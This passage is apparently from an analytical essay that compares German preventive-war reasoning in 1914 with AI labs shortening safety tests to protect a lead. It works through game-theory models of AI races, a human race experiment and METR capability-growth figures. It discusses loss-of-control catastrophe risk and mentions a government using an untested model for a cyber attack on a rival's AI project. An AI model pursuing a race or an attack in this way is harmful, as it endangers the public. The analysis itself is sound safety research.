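Lieber's argument weakens the pre-emptive explanation more than the preventive one. If German leaders expected a long war, they could not have counted on a head start of a few days to bring a quick victory. They could still have thought a long war would go better in 1914 than in 1917. Van Evera himself calls the war pre-emptive only "in some modest measure", and mostly because of the Russian and French mobilisations and Liège.

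Sagan (1986), in *1914 Revisited*, accepts that striking first seemed critical and that the war plans left little time for diplomacy, but he traces the offensive plans partly to alliances. Russia could not relieve France, and Germany could not relieve Austria, by waiting behind its own frontier. Even generals who fully understood how far machine guns, barbed wire and railways favoured the defender would still have needed to attack to help their allies. This weakens Van Evera's case that Europe's generals had embraced a "cult of the offensive" and overlooked the defender's advantages.

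A rising state usually gains by waiting, so a preventive explanation also has to explain why Russia did not wait. Levy and the historian William Mulligan examined this problem in 2017. Russia could have let Austria defeat Serbia and resumed the dispute in 1917 with a much larger army. Most German leaders seem to have expected it to do so.

Van Evera's evidence suggests two reasons why Russia did not wait. Its foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, thought that losing Serbia would open the way to German control of the Black Sea. Russia also had a motive to pre-empt Germany, because Russian officers knew that Germans were talking about preventive war. Their chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, later explained that Germany was longing for war because the Russian programme was unfinished, so mobilising against Austria alone might have brought "a terrible disaster".

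In 2021 Levy and Mulligan asked why war came in 1914 and not in one of the earlier crises. Fear of Russia cannot fully explain the timing, since Moltke had already called for war in 1912. The former chancellor Bernhard von Bülow thought the 1911 crisis over Morocco had been a bad occasion for war, because Germany would have had to attack France and Austria would not have been obliged to help. Britain made its position clear in December 1912, but in the 1914 crisis it did not decide what to do until 3 August. Austria was certain to fight in July 1914. The closing window made German leaders more willing to exploit a crisis, but they still waited for one that suited them.

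### The comparison with an AI lab

AI lab managers who expect a rival to catch up in three months are, like the German leaders, predicting when they will lose their advantage. Much of the German forecast came from the army, which gained money and influence from it, and a lab may likewise depend on estimates from people who want to launch. Acting on the forecast can also bring the date closer. German rearmament helped to produce Russia's arms programme, and a hurried launch can show rivals what is possible and give them a reason to speed up.

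Nobody will ever know how strong Russia would have been in 1917 without the war, but a lab can at least check its own forecast. Managers can write down when they expect a rival to catch up and compare that date with what happens. If rivals regularly catch up later than predicted, managers have less reason to cut the next round of tests.

Both groups also saw an advantage in moving first. German officers spoke as if hours mattered, but moving first could gain anyone a few days at most, and those days achieved little once trench warfare began. Acting sooner had many real advantages in 1914, but they did not justify a war. Anthropic's belief that a lead in AI grows by itself may be better founded, but managers would still have to estimate how much of that growth they would lose by testing for two months.

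Moltke's reply to the Kaiser was more convincing because his staff had dropped the eastern plan. A lab can get into the same position if it prepares only for good test results. By the time testers find a serious fault, the lab may have promised the model to customers and moved its research teams onto it, so a delay would be as disruptive as managers say. To avoid this, the lab would have to keep the old model running and decide before testing begins who will do what if the new one fails.

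Lab managers who dislike delays may also have a motive not to plan for one, because the plan might be used. In 1914 Russia had no plan for mobilising against Austria alone, and when ministers asked for one, the generals said it would disrupt the timetable for general mobilisation. Van Evera infers, from little direct evidence, that the staff had avoided drawing up such a plan because civilians might have used it.

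Secrecy about Liège removed a check on the army. Bethmann Hollweg did not know that the mobilisation order included an attack on the city, so he could not weigh the attack against the chance of a settlement. Similarly, a lab director who approves internal access to a new model might not realise that engineers will use it for AI research the same afternoon, with half the tests unfinished, and so might approve internal deployment without considering it.

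A leader's attempt to stop can also fail when other officials undermine it. The Kaiser's proposal reached Austria in a weaker form, and Moltke contradicted the chancellor's proposal. Similarly, a board's request for another month of tests may fail if it has to pass through managers who have already settled on a launch date. Testers are harder to mislead if they hear from the board directly.

The comparison does not hold for the decision itself. Germany chose to attack a rival, and Bethmann Hollweg's biggest uncertainties were about what Russia and Britain would do, which he could not settle by studying the German army. A lab is choosing whether to trust its own untested model. Its biggest uncertainty is what that model will do, and it can investigate that without a rival's cooperation.

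A lab manager who uses Moltke's argument to justify skipping tests overlooks a benefit of waiting that Moltke largely lacked. Moltke expected each year of peace to make Russia stronger, and he could not try out an invasion of France in the meantime. Each week of testing also shortens the lab's lead, but it may uncover a fault that would have made the lead worthless or dangerous.

Acting early also achieves less for the lab than it could have for Germany. Germany could have stopped the growth it feared by defeating Russia. A lab that launches before finishing its tests gets more use out of its lead, but its rival keeps improving at much the same speed. The lab might do better to spend the extra weeks building a stronger successor, although it would then rely on a model it had not finished testing for its most important research.

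The comparison with 1914 may make the danger for AI look too small in one respect. Germany could not go to war without the Kaiser's order and the mobilization of millions of men, and everyone involved knew that people would die. Managers at an AI lab can decide in a meeting to shorten a safety test, and they may expect no harm from it, so people who would never start a preventive war could easily do this.

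Skipping safety evaluations most resembles Germany's decision for war when a government wants to use an untested model for an attack, such as a cyber operation against a rival's AI project. The government would have to judge how the rival will respond, as Germany did, while also relying on a weapon that might not do what its operators intend.

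## Weighing more testing against a shrinking lead

Economists and game theorists have tried to work out when a developer should give up part of its lead to finish its tests. They disagree about whether a larger shared danger makes developers more careful, and much of the disagreement comes from their assumptions about the rival.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a new model and one rival close behind. Deploying first is worth 100 and deploying second is worth 20. A catastrophe caused by either developer would wipe out both prizes and leave each with a loss of 200. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if the leader deploys today, and 8% if it first spends two months testing the model and fixing its faults. These numbers are illustrative.

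Deploying today is worth:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40

Testing and then deploying first is worth:

0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 200 = 76

A leader that was sure of staying ahead would therefore test, but in practice the leader doesn't know exactly when its rival will be ready. Suppose a lead of T months means that the rival is equally likely to be ready at any point in the next T months, where T is at least 2. The chance that the rival overtakes the leader during two months of tests is then 2/T, which is 20% for a ten-month lead and 100% for a two-month lead.

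If the rival overtakes the leader and deploys an untested model, the leader comes second and still faces a 20% chance of catastrophe:

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 200 = −24

Testing is worth 76 if the leader stays ahead and −24 if it does not, which averages out at:

76 − 200/T

This exceeds 40 only if T is above about 5.6 months, which means the chance of losing first place is below 36%. A lab with a three-month lead would get about 9 from testing, so it would skip the tests. A lab with a six-month lead would get just under 43, so it should run them, but it would skip them if it underestimated its lead by one month.

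The threshold falls to about 4.1 months if the rival tests its model too, because second place is then less dangerous. This assumes the chance of losing first place is still 2/T. In practice, a rival that spent two months testing would also deploy later, so the leader could justify testing with an even shorter lead.

The gap between the prizes for first and second place affects the leader's decision more than whether the rival tests. If both places are worth 60 and the rival tests, testing is worth 39.2 to the leader and deploying at once is worth 8, however short the lead. Even if the rival skips its tests, the leader loses nothing by testing. At worst, the rival exposes the leader to the same 20% risk the leader would have taken by deploying at once.

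The table adds three further changes. The rival deploys untested unless the row says otherwise.

| Change to the example | Deploying now | Testing first | Lead needed for testing to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 76 − 200/T | 5.6 months |
| The rival also tests | 40 | 76 − 147.2/T | 4.1 months |
| Testing lowers the risk only to 15% | 40 | 55 − 158/T | 10.5 months |
| A catastrophe costs nothing beyond the lost prize | 80 | 92 − 152/T | 12.7 months |
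| A catastrophe costs 400 | 0 | 60 − 248/T | 4.1 months |
| Both places are worth 60 and the rival also tests | 8 | 39.2 | Any lead |

A real developer would struggle most with the third row, because it cannot know how much the tests will reduce the risk before running them. Regulators have the same difficulty. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, considers a regulator that wants to promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay. The regulator can guarantee both only if it knows the minimum that a given amount of safety research will achieve.

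The leader's choice can also be bad for the two developers together. If the leader deploys at once, it gets 40 and its rival gets −24, a total of 16. If the leader tests and the rival overtakes it, their payoffs swap and the total is still 16. If the leader tests and stays ahead, and the rival later deploys an equally safe model, the total is 78.4. Testing therefore never lowers their combined payoff, yet a leader whose lead is under 5.6 months will skip it. These totals exclude the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

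In this example, uncertainty about the rival makes testing risky. Testing would also shorten the time that only the leader has the technology. The example ignores this loss, which could be large if the leader planned to use those months for a strategic task.

### The "suicide region"

In the worked example, a worse catastrophe makes the leader more willing to test. The finance scholar David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the severity of a shared catastrophe has no such effect in a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks.

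Tan's model has two developers. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

V is the value of AGI and π is the probability that it is safe. D is the loss each developer suffers in a catastrophe, I is an investment that only the leader makes, and S is the share of the value that goes to second place. Tan expects S to be close to zero.

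The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer subtracts one from the other to compare leading with following. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". The difference between the lines is the extra share of the prize minus the investment. A developer that expects to suffer the catastrophe either way has no reason to consider its size when choosing.

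Suppose the investment costs 10, AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, each developer loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the developer that finishes second gets nothing.

| Threshold | Formula | Value of AGI | What is true above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | I / ((1 − 2S) × π) | 20 | Leading is better than following |
| Survival | (I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π) | 220 | The leader can expect a gain |
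| Social | (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D) / π | 420 | The two developers together can expect a gain |

Tan calls AGI values between 20 and 220 the "suicide region", where a developer deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If AGI is worth 100, the leader expects to lose 60 and the follower expects to lose 100. Each developer would rather lead than follow, but both would be better off if neither deployed. The social threshold is higher because it includes both developers' losses from a catastrophe. It would be higher still if it included losses to the rest of the world.

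If the cost of catastrophe doubles to 400, the pre-emption threshold stays at 20 and the survival threshold rises to 420, so the region between them becomes twice as wide. Tan's Proposition 3 states this result with a sign reversed. It defines the width as the pre-emption threshold minus the survival threshold, which is negative and falls as the cost rises. The conclusion holds once the order of subtraction is corrected. Developers are no more willing to deploy than before, but more of the deployments they would make anyway are no longer worth the risk.

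Unlike the cost of a catastrophe, its probability does not cancel out of Tan's formula. If the chance that AGI is safe falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the pre-emption threshold rises from 20 to 100, because an unsafe system is less likely to deliver the prize. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that the world survives, would do little to slow the race. This follows if developers learn only that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. If they learn that their systems are more likely to fail, the formula gives them some reason to wait.

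Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan applies the argument to the United States and China. Tan argues that both governments understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find similar behaviour among companies in a separate model, which UChicago Harris (2026) summarises. Firms in the model may keep racing even when the expected value of AGI is negative, because a catastrophe would hit them even if they left the market. Dziuda says they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

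### Equal safety and the "saviour premium"

Catastrophe cancels in Tan's basic model only because both developers' systems are equally safe. If a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, it gains by going first even without a prize, because it replaces a more dangerous system with a less dangerous one. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium":

D × (its own π − the rival's π)

In the numerical example, a developer that puts its own chance of safety at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4 has a premium of 20. Because that is twice the investment cost, the developer would deploy AGI that was worth nothing to it just to keep its rival from going first. A difference of 0.05 between the two estimates would be enough to lower its pre-emption threshold to zero. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers most worried about disaster may hurry the most. Tan attributes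 this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Two developers can each believe the other is more reckless and both hurry, though at least one of them is wrong. The argument is also weaker for a developer that skips tests to get ahead. If its safety advantage came from careful testing, and skipping tests lowers its chance of safety from 0.5 to 0.4, its system is no safer than the rival's and the premium disappears.

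The same formula can favour restraint. A developer that puts its rival's chance of safety at 0.6 and its own at 0.5 has a pre-emption threshold of 60 instead of 20. If the loss from a catastrophe is 400, the threshold rises to 100. A developer that trusts its rival to be safer therefore has more reason to wait as the potential loss grows.

### How much the winner takes

In Tan's account, developers also hurry because second place is worth nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that it is not obvious the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers.

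A modest second prize changes little in Tan's model. If the follower gets a quarter of the value, the pre-emption threshold rises only from 20 to 40. The suicide region doesn't disappear until the follower's share reaches about 48%, almost as much as the leader's. This is one reason Tan proposes sharing the prize, alongside financial liability for unsafe deployment.

The pre-emption threshold is already low because the investment is small compared with the other numbers. It may be even lower for a company with a finished model. The company has already spent most of the money on training, so the remaining cost of deploying, and therefore the threshold, is close to zero.

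*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies a race among three labs in which arriving first helps but does not decide the outcome. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the prospects of all three.

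A head start is worth much less here than in Tan's model. A lab that is a year ahead of two equally placed rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. By the same formula, if a lab fell two months behind, its chance would drop from 33% to about 30%.

Even so, the labs race hard, finishing in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Gan explains the gap by how much each month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the total of the monthly risks, for labs to accept it. Under the common rule, labs keep slowing down until another month would reduce it by less than 0.25%. Racing labs stop slowing down once another month would reduce it by less than 8.3%. Of that figure, 7.5 points come from competition for the prize, 0.5 from each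 lab's disregard for the risk it imposes on the others, and 0.25 from impatience.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. Competition also matters less if Gan removes the two causes in the reverse order. Removing the prize contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12%, while having each lab take full account of the risk from its own work alone lowers it to 33%.

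The 8.3% applies when all three labs slow down together. A single lab controls only a third of the risk, so it will accept a month's delay if that removes about 2.75% through its own work. The two months of tests in the worked example remove about 7% a month. A lab in Gan's race would run them, even though it would refuse many delays that reduce risk less. A mild contest can make labs move much too fast overall without making it worthwhile to skip the most useful tests.

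### What waiting can achieve

In Tan's model, the probability that AGI is safe rises with the time that developers spend on research, quickly at first and then more slowly. But the pre-emption threshold compares leading, by deploying now, with following a rival that deploys now, and AGI is equally safe in both cases. The comparison omits the option that matters most to a lab with unfinished tests, which is to deploy a safer system two months later.

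Adding that option makes the decision depend on the cost of catastrophe again. Suppose a year of research has raised the chance of safety to 0.5. At the same rate of learning, two more months would raise it to about 0.55. If AGI is worth 100, the leader expects to lose 60 by deploying now and about 44 by deploying in two months. If its rival deploys in the meantime, the leader expects to lose 100, so it should wait if the chance of that is below about 29%. If a catastrophe costs 400, that threshold rises to about 41%.

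The size of the catastrophe therefore matters whenever waiting can reduce its probability. It stops mattering only if the developer is certain that its rival will deploy during the delay. That certainty is harder to justify for two months of testing than for a pause of several years.

### A rival that might also wait

Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much the threshold for acting depends on the rival. In a nuclear standoff, a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the expected value of waiting is about zero instead of a large loss. With the same numbers as before, the threshold is then 220 instead of 20, and it rises with the cost of catastrophe. Tan attributes the difference to the lack of a second strike in an AGI race. But the AGI threshold would also be 220 if the rival held back whenever the leader did, because waiting would then avoid the catastrophe.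 Tan partly accepts this, writing that a leader could return to the survival threshold if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far from able to deploy.

Other researchers also model the rival's decision. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

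Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. Let c be 24, which is the extra expected loss from deploying untested in the worked example. One country's expected payoffs are:

| Its own choice | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 16 |
| Accelerate | 56 | 36 |

If the rival accelerates, this country does better by accelerating too. The cost of 24 is part of both payoffs in that column, so it doesn't affect the choice, just as in Tan's model. If the rival keeps to the baseline, the country avoids the cost by doing the same and gets 60, compared with 56 for accelerating. Under mutual restraint, then, neither country gains by accelerating alone.

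The result depends on whether the shared cost is greater than the expected gain from accelerating alone:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

With these numbers the gain is 20, so a cost of 24 is enough to support restraint. If x is only 0.1, because the accelerating country is almost sure to win, the gain is 32, which exceeds the cost. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma, where each prefers to accelerate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. When the cost is above the gain, they face a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

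High shared risk can therefore support restraint but does not guarantee it. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate, however large the cost. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two governments would need a shared assessment of the danger and some way to verify each other's conduct. Their model assumes that both countries have the same information and view of the risks, which may not be true of real governments. It also assumes that the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do.

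*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, describes a race to superintelligence as having two stable outcomes. In its example, a state sees a 10% chance that developing superintelligence would lead to a loss of control that threatens human survival.

Tan objects that Abraham and colleagues describe the period before a race begins, when both sides can still choose to cooperate. Once the race is under way, Tan argues, a rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice". This may fit a single, final decision about AGI, but it fits safety evaluations less well, because AI companies decide how long to test each new model, and each can see something of what its rivals did with their last one.

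Abraham and colleagues also consider repeated choices. In each round, AGI may not arrive, in which case the countries collect ordinary returns from the AI they have. If the countries stick to one pace throughout, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the baseline pace brings better returns in the meantime. Commercial pressure may work against restraint, since quick releases often bring in revenue sooner.

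Each country could also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. When AGI is far off, the threat works as long as mutual restraint brings better returns than mutual acceleration. When AGI is close, few rounds remain to punish a country that accelerates, and the prize for being first counts for more. The threat therefore becomes less effective as AGI approaches, which is also when a closing window is likely to create the most pressure.

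### How much shared risk is enough

How large the danger must be depends on what the rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate separate thresholds for a state whose rival pauses and for one whose rival races. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing removes the risk. With two evenly matched states, a winner that takes everything and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

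- If the rival pauses, a state should pause when a catastrophe would cost more than about 1.6 times the value of winning.
- If the rival races, it should pause only when a catastrophe would cost more than about 8.9 times the value of winning.

If losing safely is worth 30% as much as winning, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. The worked example's catastrophe, whose harm is twice the value of winning, lies between the thresholds in both cases, so the state would pause if its rival is cautious and race if its rival is reckless.

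Contrary to Tan's result, a large enough danger can make a state pause even when its rival does not, because pausing in this model makes the state's own system safe if it still wins. A leader that spends two months on tests can likewise hope that its system will be safe if it wins.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion for two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved ahead of that research. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable pattern among strategies that depend on the firms' current positions. In a middle range, racing and "pacing" are both stable. In pacing, firms that are level with each other advance no faster than safety research. When the danger is high enough, permanent racing by both firms is no longer stable,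 because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

The choice in the middle range can be close. In one example, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it tries slowing down and 0.3448 if it races, a difference of about 1.5%. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the same leader does better by slowing down.

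These firms can see each other's progress. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that learn only after a delay when a rival has stopped, and that suspect the rival might never stop. If the firms trust each other too little, both continue until disaster strikes, even when each would prefer to stop if the other did.

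## How race position and beliefs about rivals affect risk-taking

A lab that thinks its rivals are far behind can finish its tests without much worry. Game theorists have found that better information about rivals can make a race more dangerous, even when it corrects a lab's mistaken beliefs. They disagree about whether the leader or the follower is more likely to cut corners.

### Knowing how close a rival is

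*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI works as intended equals the team's safety level. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

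A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger team is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6, the weaker team can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from letting it win. The weaker team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, and winning would then be worth nearly 0.4, so it would do so. If the stronger team chooses 0.4 instead, the weaker team can expect 0.2 from losing. To win, it would have to cut its safety below 0.2, which is no longer worthwhile. The stronger team therefore stays in front only if its safety is no higher than:

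gap in capability / enmity = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

It wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. If the gap were 0.4, it could still win with a safety level of 0.8, and with a gap of 0.5 or more it could win while being completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which nobody knows anything, even about themselves. They assume that chance gives each team a capability between zero and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with the speed gained by skimping on safety. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

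| Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when all the teams are weak. When the teams also know each other's capabilities, even two strong teams can end up in a dangerous race if their capabilities are close. The last row shows an exception. When skill matters little and enmity is moderate, openness between the teams lowers the risk.

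More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, the three risks in the first row rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them.

They thought total ignorance was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when people knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's labs can try each other's released models, so the last two columns are more relevant. Those columns never differ by more than 11 percentage points, while halving enmity lowers the risk in the last column by 16 to 19 points.

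The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. In their model, a state's chance of beating its one rival is:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × gap in score))

The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that is 0.2 ahead has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. When m is low, a state gains little by cutting safety, so it usually cuts less.

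States that discover they are far apart in capabilities compete less, while states that discover they are close cut their safety sharply. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, publishing everyone's capabilities makes the race more dangerous when decisiveness (m) is above 6 and safer when it is below. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one and low when progress depends on searching for an idea that works. By that reasoning, a race to scale up known methods is more decisive than one that depends on a breakthrough.

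The paper illustrates the model with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were producing them "like sausages". The United States hurried to build its own. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

Accurate news of a rival's progress can also cause haste. President Eisenhower did not treat the American satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. An American launch failed that December, and the first US satellite reached orbit in January 1958. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to fit their model, so they are not evidence of how common such reactions are.

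In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster, but AI labs that come second usually deploy their systems too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states invest less in safety when the loser can also cause a disaster, because each bears the full burden of its precautions but controls only part of the risk. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is at its maximum, states that know nothing about their capabilities choose half as much safety as in the basic version, unless they were already at the upper limit there.

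In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage also disagree about openness and speed. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI arrives in which states are unsure what their rivals can do. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Openness could reduce miscalculation between governments, as Kreps hopes, but still lead two evenly matched labs to shorten their tests.

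### Frustrated followers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, the weaker team never wins, so its recklessness matters only as a threat. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the follower can also deploy. Two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period each state can deploy a version of it or wait until it understands the technology better. Deploying a more capable version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well.

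A simplified calculation shows when the follower will gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1, and losing is worth −e, where e is again the enmity. If the follower deploys now, it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and some chance of winning, and if neither happens, it loses. When e is 0.5, deploying is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 20%. When e is 0.25, the chance has to be above 60%.

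A follower with a capable model and a strong fear of losing is dangerous. If the follower catches up with the leader, it can deploy an equally effective version that it understands better, which lowers the overall risk. The leader may also deploy early while the follower is behind, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

If enmity is moderate or the follower has little chance of winning, the follower waits instead. The risk then rises when it catches up, because both states now have something worth deploying. A close race can therefore be safer or more dangerous than an unequal one.

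In Stafford and colleagues' model, a longer lead reduces the danger if the follower falls so far behind that it stops trying, but a follower that falls only slightly further behind may become more reckless. This complicates Anthropic's case for lengthening the American lead.

They also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall chance of disaster. In one example with low enmity, both states hold back their most powerful versions while each use carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If safety research lowers that risk to just under 17%, both deploy those versions at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Further improvements then reduce the danger. For a lab, the equivalent would be a new safeguard that fixes part of a problem and leads managers to launch a model they would otherwise have held back.

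### An experiment with a two-player race

These predictions come from calculations about rational players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a similar race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each running a company that was developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

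The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid 2.4 for an unsafe choice and 1 for a safe one if the other player chose safe, or 2 and 0.6 if the other player chose unsafe.

Unsafe choices carried a private risk. Anyone who won or tied for first place could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that person had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by their group's maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, for example, someone who chose unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% chance.

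The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people who liked risk in a separate test to make more unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. The 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically.

The size of the prize may partly explain why. In a nine-round race, two people who always play safe get 59 each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that person wins outright and can expect about 103 in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group, so the first unsafe move greatly raised the expected payoff in both.

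Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after people did not behave as their original model predicted. Participants in this group made somewhat more unsafe choices than those in the other two, so people did respond to risk when the difference was large. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the regression results and the discussion support this one.

The researchers also looked for patterns they had not registered in advance, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. In a simple regression, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. In the type of regression the researchers had registered, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high for participants who had just played safe themselves, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical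 significance. That regression adjusts for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, and those differences may explain part of the apparent copying.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both people had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose unsafe development next. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the regression controlled for first-round choices, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it did not. Among people who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimate was in the opposite direction, and those in front were more likely to choose it again.

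The researchers also built a model in which players imitate successful strategies. When the maximum risk is 10%, the best strategy is to always choose unsafe development. At 60%, it is to start with an unsafe move and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it is to start with a safe move and then copy. But to match the experiment, the researchers had to assume that players largely ignored differences in payoff and often acted at random, so the fit is weak evidence that people were using these strategies.

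The experiment is most relevant to a lab that sees a rival cutting back on safety tests. That lab might shorten its own tests even if it isn't especially inclined to take risks and its managers know the danger. Participants could see every move their opponent made, whereas a lab often has to guess how thoroughly a rival tested its model. If people copy what they believe a rival is doing, a false rumour about skipped tests could have the same effect as a true one.

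The experiment cannot show that competition itself makes people reckless, because every participant had a rival. It also cannot test the implication of Tan's model that people ignore a catastrophe that would hit them no matter who caused it, because each setback hurt only the person who took the risk. Unlike the online participants, lab managers have months to decide, colleagues who can object and a reputation to lose.

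### Converting months into capability

To use any of these models, a lab has to know how far ahead it is. Months are a convenient measure, but the same number of months can be a much larger gap in capability when AI is improving faster.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published in November, METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks. If that rate holds, a developer that is 3.6 months ahead can handle tasks twice as long as its rival can. The general formula is:

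ratio of task lengths = 2^(lead in months / 3.6)

| Lead | Doublings | The leader's tasks compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2 times as long |
| 2 months | 0.6 | 1.5 times as long |
| 3.6 months | 1 | Twice as long |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times as long |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times as long |
| 24 months | 6.7 | About 100 times as long |

Anthropic estimates that US systems are "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. If "several" means four or more, that lead would be at least a twofold advantage in task length. Anthropic hopes to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which at this rate would be a 10- to 100-fold advantage. If progress slowed and task length doubled only every 7.2 months, a 12-month lead would be about a threefold advantage.

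The formula can also convert a gap in task length into a lead in time. If one lab's best model can handle 20-hour tasks and its rival's can handle 16-hour tasks, the lead is about five weeks. A measurement error of 25% could hide a lead of that size or create a false one.

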